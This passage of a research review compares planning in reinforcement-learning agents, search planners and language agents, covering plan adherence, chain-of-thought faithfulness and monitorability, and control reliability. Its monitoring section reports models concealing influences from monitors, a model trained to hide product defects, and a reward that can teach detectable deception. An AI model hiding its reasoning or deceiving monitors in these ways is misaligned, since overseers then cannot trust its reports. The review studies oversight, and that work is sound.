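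The probes for permitted actions still worked well on the larger problems, even in the model that never reached a goal there, so information about the rules was not enough for planning. Emami and colleagues didn't change the activations to see whether the plans changed, so the models may not use this information.

### What "model-free" leaves out

The Sokoban network learned from reward, without a separate world model, but before moving it forms a path, checks it against the walls and revises it. Bush and colleagues define a planning agent as one that forms plans, evaluates their consequences and acts on them. By that definition, the network plans while choosing its moves, so "model-free" describes only its training.

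Unlike the Q-learner with the emptied chest, the Sokoban network can replan without further training when it sees a new wall, as examples from Bush and colleagues show. But its rules for how boxes move are fixed in its kernels, so if boxes began to slide two squares instead of one, it would presumably need retraining, unlike an agent that can correct a separate world model.

The evidence for this kind of planning in model-free agents is still narrow. Sokoban suits a network whose internal state is arranged as a grid. Bush and colleagues found similar signs in a version of Pac-Man and in a different type of network, but they leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment. Leela is a weaker example because its policy network learned from the results of tree searches, which already involve look-ahead.

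Interpreting even the Sokoban network took several studies, and the most detailed one left more than a fifth of the channels unlabelled. The researchers also knew what to look for, because a Sokoban plan consists of moves on a grid. Gemma-3-27B has about 21,000 times as many parameters and does not work on a grid. Researchers can test it for a particular plan, such as a planned rhyme, but they cannot list every plan it forms.

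## Does a written plan show what the agent will do?

A language agent writes its plan in words, so anyone can read it, unlike a plan hidden inside a network. Reading it shows what the agent will do only if the plan has several properties, any one of which can be missing when the others are present.

| Property | How to test it | How it could fail in the start room |
|---|---|---|
| A person can read the plan | Ask people what it means | The plan is a list of numbers |
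| The agent carries it out | Compare the plan with the actions | The agent writes "key, passage, chest" and takes the coin |
| The text causes the action | Change the text and see whether the action changes | The agent picks up the key even if someone replaces its plan with "take the coin" |
| An observer can detect a given behaviour from the text | Ask an observer who sees only the text | The agent chose the key because someone remarked that gold is lucky, but its plan mentions only the chest |

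Whether the last property holds depends on what the observer wants to know. In the example about gold, an observer can correctly predict from the plan that the agent will open the chest, but can't tell that the remark made a difference. An observer can also predict an action from text that didn't cause it, for example if the agent would have picked up the key out of habit anyway.

### Do agents carry out the plans they declare?

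In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (September 2026), Oota, Herrera and colleagues had language agents choose one of four planning modes before each task. A predefined plan is a fixed list of steps. A sequential plan can change after every step. A hierarchical plan divides the task into subgoals for separate workers. In search mode, the agent carries out several candidate plans and a judge picks the best result.

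An ordinary ReAct agent then received the plan in its prompt but did not have to follow it. A program matched the plan's steps to the agent's actions and counted the plan as followed only if every step it could score happened in the planned order. The agent could take other actions in between.

The three models followed between 12 and 45 percent of their plans in household tasks (ALFWorld), software repairs (SWE-bench Verified) and one set of web tasks (Mind2Web). In a second set of web tasks, WebArena, they followed between 42 and 68 percent. They followed longer plans much less often. In ALFWorld, they followed an average of 41 percent of plans with four or five steps, but only 12 percent of plans with six or seven. If the models dropped each step independently with the same probability, they would follow about 27 percent of the longer plans. They probably write longer plans for harder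 tasks, which may explain why the actual figure is lower.

These percentages are uncertain because people don't agree well on what counts as keeping a plan. Two people who checked 100 runs had an agreement score of 0.35, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The program's score against each of them was about the same. The measure also counts a sensible change of plan as a failure, such as when an agent finds the passage blocked and abandons the rest of its list.

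Oota and colleagues also built a separate harness for each mode, which makes the agent work the way it declared. The table shows success rates for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

| Tasks | ReAct, no plan | ReAct with a plan in the prompt | Declared mode enforced | Best single mode for all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 44.0% | 48.0% | 72.1% | 91.8% (search) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 38.4% | 36.0% | 41.5% | 44.2% (hierarchical) |
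| WebArena | 45.5% | 47.2% | 46.0% | 58.0% (search) |
| Mind2Web | 5.8% | 3.8% | 5.1% | 5.7% (search) |

Enforcing the declared mode helped a lot in ALFWorld and a little in SWE-bench, but not in WebArena. On every set of tasks, the model would have done better by always using the best single mode. Oota and colleagues found no reliable sign that the models matched modes to tasks better than a random assignment of the same mix would. Search gets several attempts, but this doesn't fully explain its lead. With three runs and the same judge, ReAct was still 12 to 38 percentage points behind search in ALFWorld, depending on the model.

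Enforcement also doesn't guarantee that the agent finishes its plan. DeepSeek's hierarchical plans in ALFWorld had about 13 steps, and the agent completed them all before its budget ran out in only 37 percent of tasks.

A plan that looks good is not much more likely to succeed than one that looks worse. A language model rated DeepSeek's ALFWorld plans from 0 to 3. The ReAct agent's plans averaged 2.84, and the agent succeeded about 48 percent of the time. Search plans averaged only 2.53 but succeeded about 91 percent of the time. Within each mode, the correlation between a plan's rating and success was at most 0.19.

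A plan can affect what an agent does even if the agent doesn't follow it exactly. *From Plan to Action* (2026) examined 21,120 runs of a programming agent that received its plan from the researchers. A standard plan raised the success rate, but a poor plan was worse than no plan. Periodic reminders of the plan reduced violations.

### Can the plan work at all?

An agent can follow its plan faithfully and still fail because one of the steps is impossible. Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* that a success rate can't support the claim that an agent plans, because it hides such errors. In October 2026, they described 50 tasks, ten of them unsolvable, to language models in ordinary words. They kept a hidden formal model of each task in PDDL, the planning language that Corrêa and colleagues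 used, and checked against it whether every action was possible and whether the agent had reached the goal.

The models either wrote a complete plan in advance or acted one step at a time. When acting, they could inspect the situation at any point, but an impossible action ended the attempt. GPT-4o had the best result on the solvable tasks in both settings, with 78 percent for complete plans and 40 percent for acting. An acting agent had enough calls to write a complete plan first and then carry it out, so the environment can't explain the drop. The agents inspected the situation before only 7 percent of their actions, and about two thirds of their attempts at solvable tasks ended with an impossible action.

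The models also rarely noticed that a task had no solution, doing so in 32 of 360 attempts, or 9 percent. In a start room where nothing can open the chest, such a model would probably still write a plan for opening it.

All four models came from the GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 families, which weren't trained to reason at length, so these percentages are a poor guide to current agents. But the method works for any agent in an environment whose rules someone can write down. It can also find an impossible step before the agent takes it.

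### Does the text cause the action?

In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) tested this in October 2026 with a small file system. The agent has to move unlocked files and leave locked ones alone. Occasionally, a message reports that a file's lock has changed but doesn't give its new state, so the agent has to work it out from the history. Without reasoning, 22.8 percent of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file involved a locked one, compared with about 2 percent when it reasoned before each action.

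The content of the reasoning mattered. A row of dots of the same length didn't produce the same benefit, and neither did an accurate table of the locks. Mouseli and Moayedi then gave the agent reasoning written for a history in which one lock was different. The agent acted on this reasoning, even though its own history contradicted it.

So the text can cause an action and still be wrong, particularly when it is old. In 75 cases, the agent had correctly noted that a file was unlocked, but a later message meant that it was now locked. The agent moved the locked file 31 times when it kept its notes but didn't reason again, 21 times when it kept its notes and reasoned again, and 10 times when it had no notes. An old note can therefore mislead a language agent much as an old value misleads the Q-learner after someone has emptied the chest.

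Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, studied when gpt-oss-20b decides on its next move in a grid with a key and a locked door. They interrupted the model at many points in its reasoning and made it choose a move immediately. Inserting the beginning of its reasoning from a different situation changed the move it chose, so the text affected the decision. But the preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. Where the model explicitly wrote down its choice, it had nearly always settled on that move earlier, typically about 500 tokens before. The first half of the text may therefore help the model decide, while much of the second half explains a decision it has already made.

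The text also affects some agents more than others. In *Agentic Critical Training* (2026), researchers inserted a plausible but wrong argument for one of two actions in ALFWorld. The original model chose the action it supported 82 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for a model trained to compare actions. The trained model is harder to mislead, but a reader can also predict less about its actions from the text it is given.

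*When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) found even less influence in a robot that writes its reasoning before it moves. Changing "grasp" to "release" in the text altered the gripper's command in 19 percent of cases, less often than replacing the text with gibberish did. A person could understand the robot's written reasoning but couldn't rely on it to predict what the gripper would do.

### Measuring faithfulness and monitorability

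Reasoning is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. Nobody can observe that whole computation, so researchers measure something related. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, measure how much the text helps an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions:

gain = (accuracy with the text − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

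If the observer is right 70 percent of the time without the text and 80 percent with it, the gain is one third, because the error rate falls from 30 percent to 20. An inconsistent model scores badly even if the text accurately reports its reasoning, because no explanation can help an observer predict random choices.

Monitorability is how well a monitor, usually another language model, can detect a particular behaviour from the text. A common test adds a hint to the prompt and asks the monitor whether the hint influenced the answer. But the model being tested might have given the same answer without the hint. *Learning to Be Monitored* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) works out how much this matters.

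Suppose an agent picks the key 40 percent of the time without a hint and 80 percent with one. The hint then caused at least half of the key choices in the second group. Call this fraction R, so R = 0.5. If the monitor detects the hint's influence in a fraction D of all the key choices made with the hint, its detection rate for the choices that the hint caused is between

(D + R − 1) / R and D / R

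with limits of 0 and 1. For D = 0.6, this gives a range from 20 to 100 percent. A widely used score takes the upper end, so it can make a monitor look much better than it is. If the agent never picks the key without the hint, R is 1 and both ends equal 60 percent.

### Influences that go unmentioned

Duzan and Cooper Stickland tested seven reasoning models, including Claude Opus 4.5, in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (August 2026). They added an irrelevant detail to a task, such as a remark that one airline had faced criticism over its labour practices, and examined the cases where it changed the model's behaviour. They either mentioned the detail in passing or told the model to act on it without saying so. They told the GPT-5-based monitor which detail to look for.

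| Task | Influence detected, detail in passing | Influence detected, detail with instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday choices | 16% | 62% |
| Ratings of essays, job applicants, patients and creative writing | 57% | 68% |
| Hard questions, with the correct answer always in the same position in the examples | 5% for six models, 75% for Grok 3 Mini | 60% |
| Choice of a software library | 93% | 94% |

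The models often wrote about the instruction despite being told not to, but they frequently left out details that had influenced them without any instruction. Tests that order a model to hide something can therefore overestimate how much a monitor would catch in ordinary use.

Detection improved when the model had to reason in order to use the detail. Duzan and Cooper Stickland divided some facts into chains of clues scattered through the prompt. The models had to connect the clues, and usually did so in writing. For everyday choices, this raised detection from 12 to 51 percent, so the monitor still missed about half the cases. For the three Claude models, the monitor received only a summary of the reasoning, which may have left out some of the evidence.

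### Why one property doesn't imply the other

In November 2026, Li, Ma and colleagues argued in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that researchers need to test faithfulness and monitorability separately. In their first case, DeepSeek-14B looked for security flaws in code. Removing an internal signal linked to one of its reasoning steps changed 15 of 59 verdicts, compared with 5 to 11 for random signals. This is modest evidence that the written step corresponds to something the model uses. Three language models, given the correct answers, then judged its analyses. Their combined verdict was right 42 percent of the time, while calling every analysis correct would have been right 53 percent. A monitor may therefore fail because the subject is too hard for it, even if the reasoning is faithful.

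In the second case, the prompt mentioned an expert who supported a wrong answer. A monitor was right all 22 times about whether the expert had swayed the model. But it could have done this by checking only the final answer, so its success doesn't show that the reasoning was faithful. Neither case proves that the reasoning was faithful or unfaithful. They show only that evidence for one property can't replace evidence for the other.

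Lewis-Lim and colleagues measured both properties in the same models and found a clearer separation. They trained 15 variants of three models to reason more briefly. Faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of the variants, mainly because their answers became less consistent. Monitors remained almost as good at detecting when a model had adapted its answer to a user's opinions, even when the reasoning was up to 70 percent shorter. Their accuracy dropped sharply only with the heaviest shortening, in a test with misleading hints about medical questions.

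### Training models to be easier to monitor

Two studies from October 2026 found that training can improve detection. In Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), *Monitorability Is Trainable*, the model writes several pieces of reasoning for the same prompt. Apart from an adjustment for length, its reward for each is

log(probability of the output after its own reasoning / average probability after all the pieces)

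If "take the key" has a probability of 0.9 after the agent's own reasoning and an average probability of 0.6 across all the pieces of reasoning, the reward is log(0.9/0.6), or about 0.41. Vague reasoning that would fit any choice gets a reward of 0. A penalty discourages changes in which outputs follow a given text, so that words keep their usual meaning.

Anwar and colleagues tried this training on a customer-service model that had learned to hide product defects. The model denied a defect in 56 percent of cases before the training and 25 percent afterwards. The monitor caught 40 percent of the denials before the training and 93 percent afterwards. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the improvement, because the average length hardly changed. In this test and one on programming, the reasoning also had more influence on the output and matched it more often. On three safety benchmarks, detection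 improved but the measured influence of the reasoning did not increase.

Fu and colleagues used three training methods to encourage three models to describe how a hint affected them, then evaluated the results with three monitors. A score based on the upper limit for detection rose in all 27 combinations of model, method and monitor, and one based on the lower limit rose in 26. The researchers don't claim that the reasoning became more faithful.

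One of the methods could also train the model to deceive. It gives a reward of 4 if the model shows the behaviour that the hint encourages and attributes it to the hint, and 0 if it does neither. Some hints encourage deception, so a model can get a higher reward by deceiving in a way the monitor can detect than by staying honest. A higher detection score therefore doesn't mean that the model behaves better.

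### How the other agents compare

The same four properties can separate in agents that write nothing.

| What the agent exposes | Can a person read it? | Does the agent follow it? | Does it cause the action? | What can an observer detect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Q-learner's values | Yes, as numbers | Yes, except when it explores | Yes | The next action, but no reason for it |
| A trained PPO agent's value estimate | Yes, as a number | It doesn't specify an action | No | How well the agent expects to do |
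| A search tree with known rules | Yes, though it can be very large | For one action, then it searches again | Yes | Which outcomes it considered |
| MuZero's search tree | Only the actions, rewards and values | For one action, then it searches again | Yes | Expected rewards, but not the situations behind them |
| A language plan | Yes | Often not | To a varying degree | Some behaviours much better than others |

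If we change the Q-learner's value for the key from 8.1 to 0.5, the agent takes the coin, so the value causes the choice. The value doesn't show why the agent chose the key, though, because it would also be 8.1 if the passage led to a different reward of the same size. PPO's value estimate is just as easy to read, but changing it after training doesn't affect the agent's actions, because the policy chooses them without using the estimate.

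A search tree contains more of the reason for a choice. In the start room, a person could follow the branch from the key to the chest and see where the 8.1 comes from. They could also remove the chest from the model, run the search again with the same random numbers, and see how the choice changes. An executable world model allows the same test. But if the search stops at the passage and uses a learned value of 9 for the rest, the tree doesn't show where the 9 comes from.

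A person can rerun MuZero's search, but would have to train a probe on its hidden states to learn whether the search predicts that the agent will enter a particular room. Dreamer's states are easier to inspect because its world model can turn them back into images. However, those images show what the model predicts during training, and the finished policy acts without predicting future states.

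## Which gives more reliable control, alone or combined?

An agent's plan can be easy to read even if the agent drops the key it is carrying one time in ten. Reliable control means that the agent gets the same result on repeated runs, respects its constraints, recovers from disturbances and responds promptly when its goal changes. An agent can do well on one of these and badly on another, so they need separate tests.

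### Repeated runs and disturbances

To measure consistency, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* runs each task several times. If the agent succeeds in a fraction p of the runs, the task scores

(2p − 1)²

and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. An agent that opens the chest nine times in ten gets 0.64. An agent that drops the key every time gets 1, because the measure ignores whether the result is any good.

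The study ran 15 models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, five times on each task in web research and customer service. Outcome consistency was low for all of them, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The measure slightly overstates consistency. An agent that succeeds at random half the time should score 0 under the formula, but with five runs its average score is 0.2.

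The same models recovered well from some disturbances. Most lost little accuracy when tools failed at random 20 percent of the time, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions without changing their meaning.

A trained PPO policy is perfectly repeatable if it always takes its most likely action and nothing in the environment is random. It also recovers easily from familiar disturbances. If someone pushes the agent back to the start of the passage, it walks down again. But in a room unlike any it trained in, the network still produces an action, and an observer can't tell from the action that it is a guess.

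A planner that simulates can work out what to do in an unfamiliar room, as long as its model is accurate for that room. If the model is wrong, searching harder can make its errors more damaging. Suppose every route has a true value of 0, and the model's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The best-looking of ten routes will appear to be worth about 1.5, and the best-looking of 1,000 will appear to be worth about 3.2. In both cases, the planner takes the best-looking route and gets 0.

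### When the chest loses its value

If the reward in the chest drops from 10 to 0.5, the key is worth only 0.81 × 0.5 = 0.405, so the agent should take the coin. As with the emptied chest, the Q-learner needs three more trips to correct its old value of 8.1 for the key, and each trip earns 0.595 less than the coin would have. A model-based agent can switch to the coin as soon as it receives the new reward. A person can tell a language agent about the change in one sentence, but the agent may not act on it.

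Psychologists use almost the same test to separate habits from goal-directed behaviour. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* describes the usual version. Rats learn to press a lever for food, with either moderate or extensive training. The experimenters then make the food undesirable to half of them, for example by letting them eat their fill. Finally, all the rats can press the lever again, but no food arrives, so they can't learn from new experience that pressing is no longer worthwhile. The rats that no longer want the food press less if their training was moderate, but keep pressing if it was extensive.

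The Q-learner would fail this test after any amount of training, so stored values alone can't explain how the moderately trained rats behaved. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* reproduces the pattern in a simulated animal that has both a habitual and a goal-directed system.

The evidence in people is weaker. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five failed attempts to induce habits, with no sign that extensive training made people less sensitive to the change in value. Gillan, Otto and colleagues (2015), in *Model-based learning protects against forming habits*, linked greater reliance on model-based learning to weaker habits. The test can also mislead, because a person who still quite likes the food has a good reason to keep pressing. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) argue in *The evaluation of devaluation*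 that a procedure that hardly reduces the value of the outcome can make goal-directed actions look like habits.

### Do language agents act on a new goal?

The closest equivalent for language agents is in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, by Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026). They took a moment from a recorded task, such as when an agent stands by a shelf with a book it has to put there. They changed the task to putting the book on the desk, but kept the history and current observation the same. The table shows how often Qwen3-4B still chose the action that suited the original task.

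| Tasks | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household (ALFWorld) | 1.4% | 21.1% | 12.6% |
| Science experiments (ScienceWorld) | 0.5% | 10.2% | 2.6% |
| Shopping (WebShop) | 10.0% | 8.6% | 34.8% |

In five of the six cases, training made the model more likely to keep repeating the old action, much like the extensively trained rats. Some of the increase may have occurred because the model learned to write valid commands, since a malformed reply counted as not repeating the action.

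Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on examples that began by restating the task, but the model still became more likely to repeat old actions as training went on. In one case, it correctly wrote that two phones belonged in the safe, then put the phone it was holding in a drawer. Penalising some of the model's unsuccessful responses a second time, under a similar but different task, helped. In the reinforcement-learning experiment, this cut repetition of the old action in WebShop from 34.8 to 28.4 percent and raised success on new kinds of ALFWorld task from 46.7 to 59.4 percent.

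Liu and colleagues tested larger models differently, replacing the task with "xxxx" and allowing the model to ask what it meant. GPT-5.6 Sol acted anyway in 81 percent of its ALFWorld responses. It acted 99.7 percent of the time when the situation suggested an obvious next step, and 28.9 percent when it still had a choice to make. This shows that the model often acts without a goal, but not that it would ignore a clear new one.

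Larger models often follow a new goal, but not all of them do. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) had models trade shares for profit for 15 steps, then changed the goal in the system prompt to minimising emissions. The GPT and Gemini 2.5 Flash models switched immediately. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch without extended reasoning, but usually switched with it. In a related test, models took over from a weaker agent that had drifted from its goal. Most identified the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but they didn't sell the shares the weaker agent had bought.

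Sonnet 4.5 also stood out in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026), where a player can abandon its current goal for a better one. The model switched in only 10 of 40 runs.

A user may also change a request halfway through. In April 2026, Zou, Miao and colleagues tested this on 165 web tasks in *When Users Change Their Mind*, interrupting each agent about 60 percent of the way through. When the user added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 met the full request about 50 percent of the time within ten further actions and about 55 percent within 30. When the user corrected a mistake in the request, Opus 4.5 succeeded more than half the time, while most models almost always failed without the correction, so it clearly used the new information. Some of its failures were probably unrelated to the interruption, because the tasks were already hard.

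All these tests change the instruction. In the start room, the instruction to collect as much reward as possible stays the same and only the chest's value changes. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tested a closer case, giving seven models pairs of prompts that differed only in what would happen if the work succeeded. Judges then compared the work without knowing which prompt had produced it. The paper reports a gap between the outcomes models prefer and how they behave. Telling an agent that the chest is now worth 0.5 may therefore be less effective than telling it to take the coin.

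### Keeping within limits

A PPO agent usually learns constraints as penalties, which discourage violations but don't rule them out. If a shortcut saves time worth 1 unit of reward and has a 1 percent chance of a penalty of 50, taking it gains 0.5 on average, so a well-trained agent takes it.

Model predictive control can build a limit into the planning problem by considering only plans that keep every predicted state within it. It then rejects any plan that sends a cart through a wall, regardless of how much reward is on the other side.

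This protects the real cart only if the model's error has a known limit and the cart can still stop safely when the plan ends. If each step can carry the cart up to 5 centimetres further than predicted, the errors can add up to 5k centimetres after k steps, so the plan has to stay at least that far from the wall. A cart travelling at 10 metres per second and braking at 5 metres per second squared needs 10 metres to stop, but a controller that looks half a second ahead won't predict a collision until the wall is 5 metres away. Engineers can prevent this by requiring every plan to end in a state from which the cart can still stop safely. An unexpectedly large disturbance may still leave no acceptable plan, so the controller also needs a fallback, such as braking as hard as possible.

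Language agents have no such protection built in. In tests by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, between 46 and 64 percent of the complete plans for solvable tasks contained an impossible step, depending on the prompting method. The researchers added a critic, a second call to the same model that reviewed each proposed action, but impossible actions still ended 66 percent of attempts, compared with 67 percent without it. The critic also used up the agent's allowance of calls, so 15 percent of attempts ran out of time, up from 0.6 percent.

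They suggest using their formal check as a validator instead, to block impossible actions before the agent takes them. In their environment, this would make every fatal mistake recoverable. They didn't test whether the agents would then recover, though a model trained to reason would presumably make better use of a rejection.

A program can also supply the allowed actions before the model chooses. *What's the Plan?* (Hirsch, Uziel and Anaby-Tavor, 2024) found that when only one of four actions was possible, GPT-4 Turbo picked it only 71 percent of the time. The paper's system, SimPlan, uses a planning tool to track the state and list the possible actions, a small language model to rank them, and a search algorithm to decide which partial plan to extend. SimPlan beat earlier planners based on language models, though block stacking and a warehouse problem remained difficult. The more recent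 PDDL-based method that helped GPT-5.4 on PlanBench also combines a language model with formal rules.

The formal rules can still be wrong or incomplete. If they don't specify that the key breaks when dropped, the validator will allow the agent to drop it. A validator that doesn't check the goal will also accept "take the coin" from an agent that is supposed to open the chest.

| Controller | What it can guarantee | What this depends on | How it can still fail |
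|---|---|---|---|
| PPO policy that always takes its most likely action | The same action for the same input | Fixed weights and exact computation | It may act badly in unfamiliar states |
| Model predictive control with constraints | The system stays within its limits | A known limit on model error and a safe end to every plan | It may pursue rewards that exist only in the model |
| Language agent | Nothing about individual steps | | It may vary between runs or propose impossible steps |
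| Language agent with a validator | No executed step breaks the formal rules | Correct rules and an accurate state | It may get stuck or pursue the wrong goal |

Some limits are hard to write as formal rules. In the customer-service tests of *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a language model judged whether agents had broken any limits. The newest models broke far fewer limits than older ones, and the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. The study leaves safety out of its overall reliability score because an average can hide a rare disaster.

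### A language model that chooses among learned skills

A language planner and a learned policy have different weaknesses, so it is natural to let the language model decide what to do and the policy decide how. In June 2026, Hösch, Sestini and colleagues at the game company Electronic Arts tested this in *Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games*. In their game, two teams of two fight over a zone. A team wins once it has held the zone for 8 seconds in total, but loses half its progress whenever one of its players dies.

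Four skills were trained separately with PPO, for 10 million steps each: moving to the zone, fighting, defending the zone and retreating to a health pickup. About twice a second, the language model Gemma 3 27B reads a short description of the game and assigns one skill to each player. That skill chooses the player's movements and shots 12.5 times a second.

The researchers compared this system with a single PPO policy trained on the whole game for 30 million steps and with a behaviour tree, which is a set of hand-written rules in order of priority. Each pair played 1,000 games.

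| Match | First side wins | Second side wins | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma with PPO skills against single PPO policy | 67.0% | 19.2% | 13.8% |
| Behaviour tree against single PPO policy | 72.2% | 16.8% | 11.0% |
| Behaviour tree against Gemma with PPO skills | 51.5% | 46.4% | 2.1% |

Across all its games, the single PPO policy killed about two opponents for every death, compared with 0.9 for the combined system. It had learned to fight well, often from a distance, but not to win the zone. It also coped worst with unfamiliar opponents. It had trained against copies of itself and a simple scripted team, and it won only 1 of 90 games against people, while the combined system won 23 and the behaviour tree 12.

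Hösch and colleagues describe the combined system and the behaviour tree as statistically equivalent. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.10), but that isn't evidence that the two are equally good. The tree won 52.6 percent of the games that weren't drawn (95 percent interval about 49 to 56 percent), so it could have a small but real advantage.

It is also unclear how much of the gain over the single policy comes from the language model. Gemma received information about the whole team, while each player under the single policy had only its own observations. The four skills had 40 million training steps in total. Gemma's prompt also included rules for when to use each skill and how to divide the work, such as that only one player needs to be in the zone. A behaviour tree with much the same rules did at least as well without a language model. The results are good evidence for dividing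 the task into skills, but weaker evidence for having a language model choose among them. A fairer test would train a small network to choose among the same four skills with the same information.

The combined system isn't much easier to understand than the behaviour tree. To save time, the prompt limited Gemma's reply to two numbers without reasoning, so a person can see which skill it chose but not why.

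### Robots with two speeds

Robot systems often use the same division because an arm may need a new command 30 times a second, while a large model can take a second to produce a plan. In *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2026) built such a system from π0.5, a model that turns images and instructions into robot movements. A language model with 2 billion parameters writes a list of waypoints, each with a target position for the joints, the state of the gripper and a duration. A smaller network with 300 million parameters then produces the movements that lead to each waypoint. The language model writes its plan in special tokens rather than ordinary words.

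The first version of Xie and colleagues' planner was too slow. It wrote each waypoint one number at a time, and a plan took 1,094 milliseconds on a robot with two arms. The robot made a new plan after each movement between waypoints, which typically lasted about 400 milliseconds, so the arms moved only 29 percent of the time. Changing the planner to produce a whole waypoint at once cut planning to 125 milliseconds, and the arms then moved 66 percent of the time.

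The smaller network also made little use of the plan. When the researchers replaced each target position with the arm's current position, success on a set of long simulated tasks didn't fall. The network could work out what to do from the images and the instruction alone. Such a system can look reliable until the goal changes. If the planner moved the target from the chest to the coin, the arm might well continue to the chest.

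Xie and colleagues fixed this by feeding the target into every layer of the smaller network, and by sometimes blurring or removing it during training so that the network couldn't use it as a shortcut. Erasing the targets now lowered success on the long tasks by 7.4 percentage points, so the network was now using the plan. Average success over four sets of simulated tasks rose from 95.9 to 98.5 percent, compared with 96.9 percent for the original π0.5. On the real robot, the versions succeeded about equally often, and the clear gain was in speed.

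Some newer designs combine slow planning and fast control in one small network. In *Hierarchical Reasoning Action Head for Tiny Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a slow planner processes the camera images and a fast executor tracks the robot's body, and each updates its own list of numbers. This avoids repeating the compute-heavy image processing at every fast step. However, a person can't read the plan or correct it in words.

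### Failures at the join

Dividing a task into subgoals can remove some failures of both search and language planning. *Think Hierarchically, Act Optimally* (Kumar, Khatri and Karande, 2026) used Llama-3.1-8B to divide household tasks in ALFWorld into subgoals, then a small tree search to find the actions within each one. On 100 tasks, the combination succeeded 65 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for subgoals alone, 28 percent for search alone and 19 percent for ReAct. ReAct did far better on ALFWorld in the FLARE experiments, so the baselines here may have been unusually weak.

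With three possible actions at each of 12 steps, an agent has 531,441 sequences to search. Dividing the task into three subgoals of four steps each reduces that to 3 × 81 = 243, but it also rules out every sequence that doesn't pass through those subgoals. If the language model wrongly makes the coin the first subgoal, an agent that searches perfectly will still take the coin.

In *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) deal with this risk by loosening the language model's control during training. In their system, a language model writes code that sets goals for a PPO agent in Crafter and lists which actions suit each goal. Each action not on the list is still allowed with probability ξ, which starts at 1, falls to 0 two fifths of the way through training, then rises back to 1 and stays there for the last fifth.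 The list therefore guides exploration in the middle of training but doesn't limit what the agent finally learns. Qi and colleagues report that the system matched or beat earlier methods in which a language model guides a PPO agent. Loosening the list in this way would be a mistake if it were meant to prevent accidents.

Switching between skills causes problems that a single policy doesn't have. Hösch and colleagues think Gemma sometimes switched too early, partly because it had no information about how well the current skill was going. A switch could also start the new skill in a situation that wasn't covered in its training. For example, the defending skill was trained in scenes built for defending, so it may fail if it starts halfway through a retreat. Rare failures of this kind add up over many switches, like mistakes in carrying out a long plan, so a task can fail often even if every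 skill works perfectly from its usual starting point.

The slowest part of the system also limits how quickly it can change goals. Gemma chooses a skill about every half second, so a player may continue with an outdated one for that long, plus the time Gemma takes to reply. The planner can choose only among existing skills. If the chest loses its value and a language model correctly chooses the coin instead, that choice is useless unless someone has trained a skill for picking up the coin.
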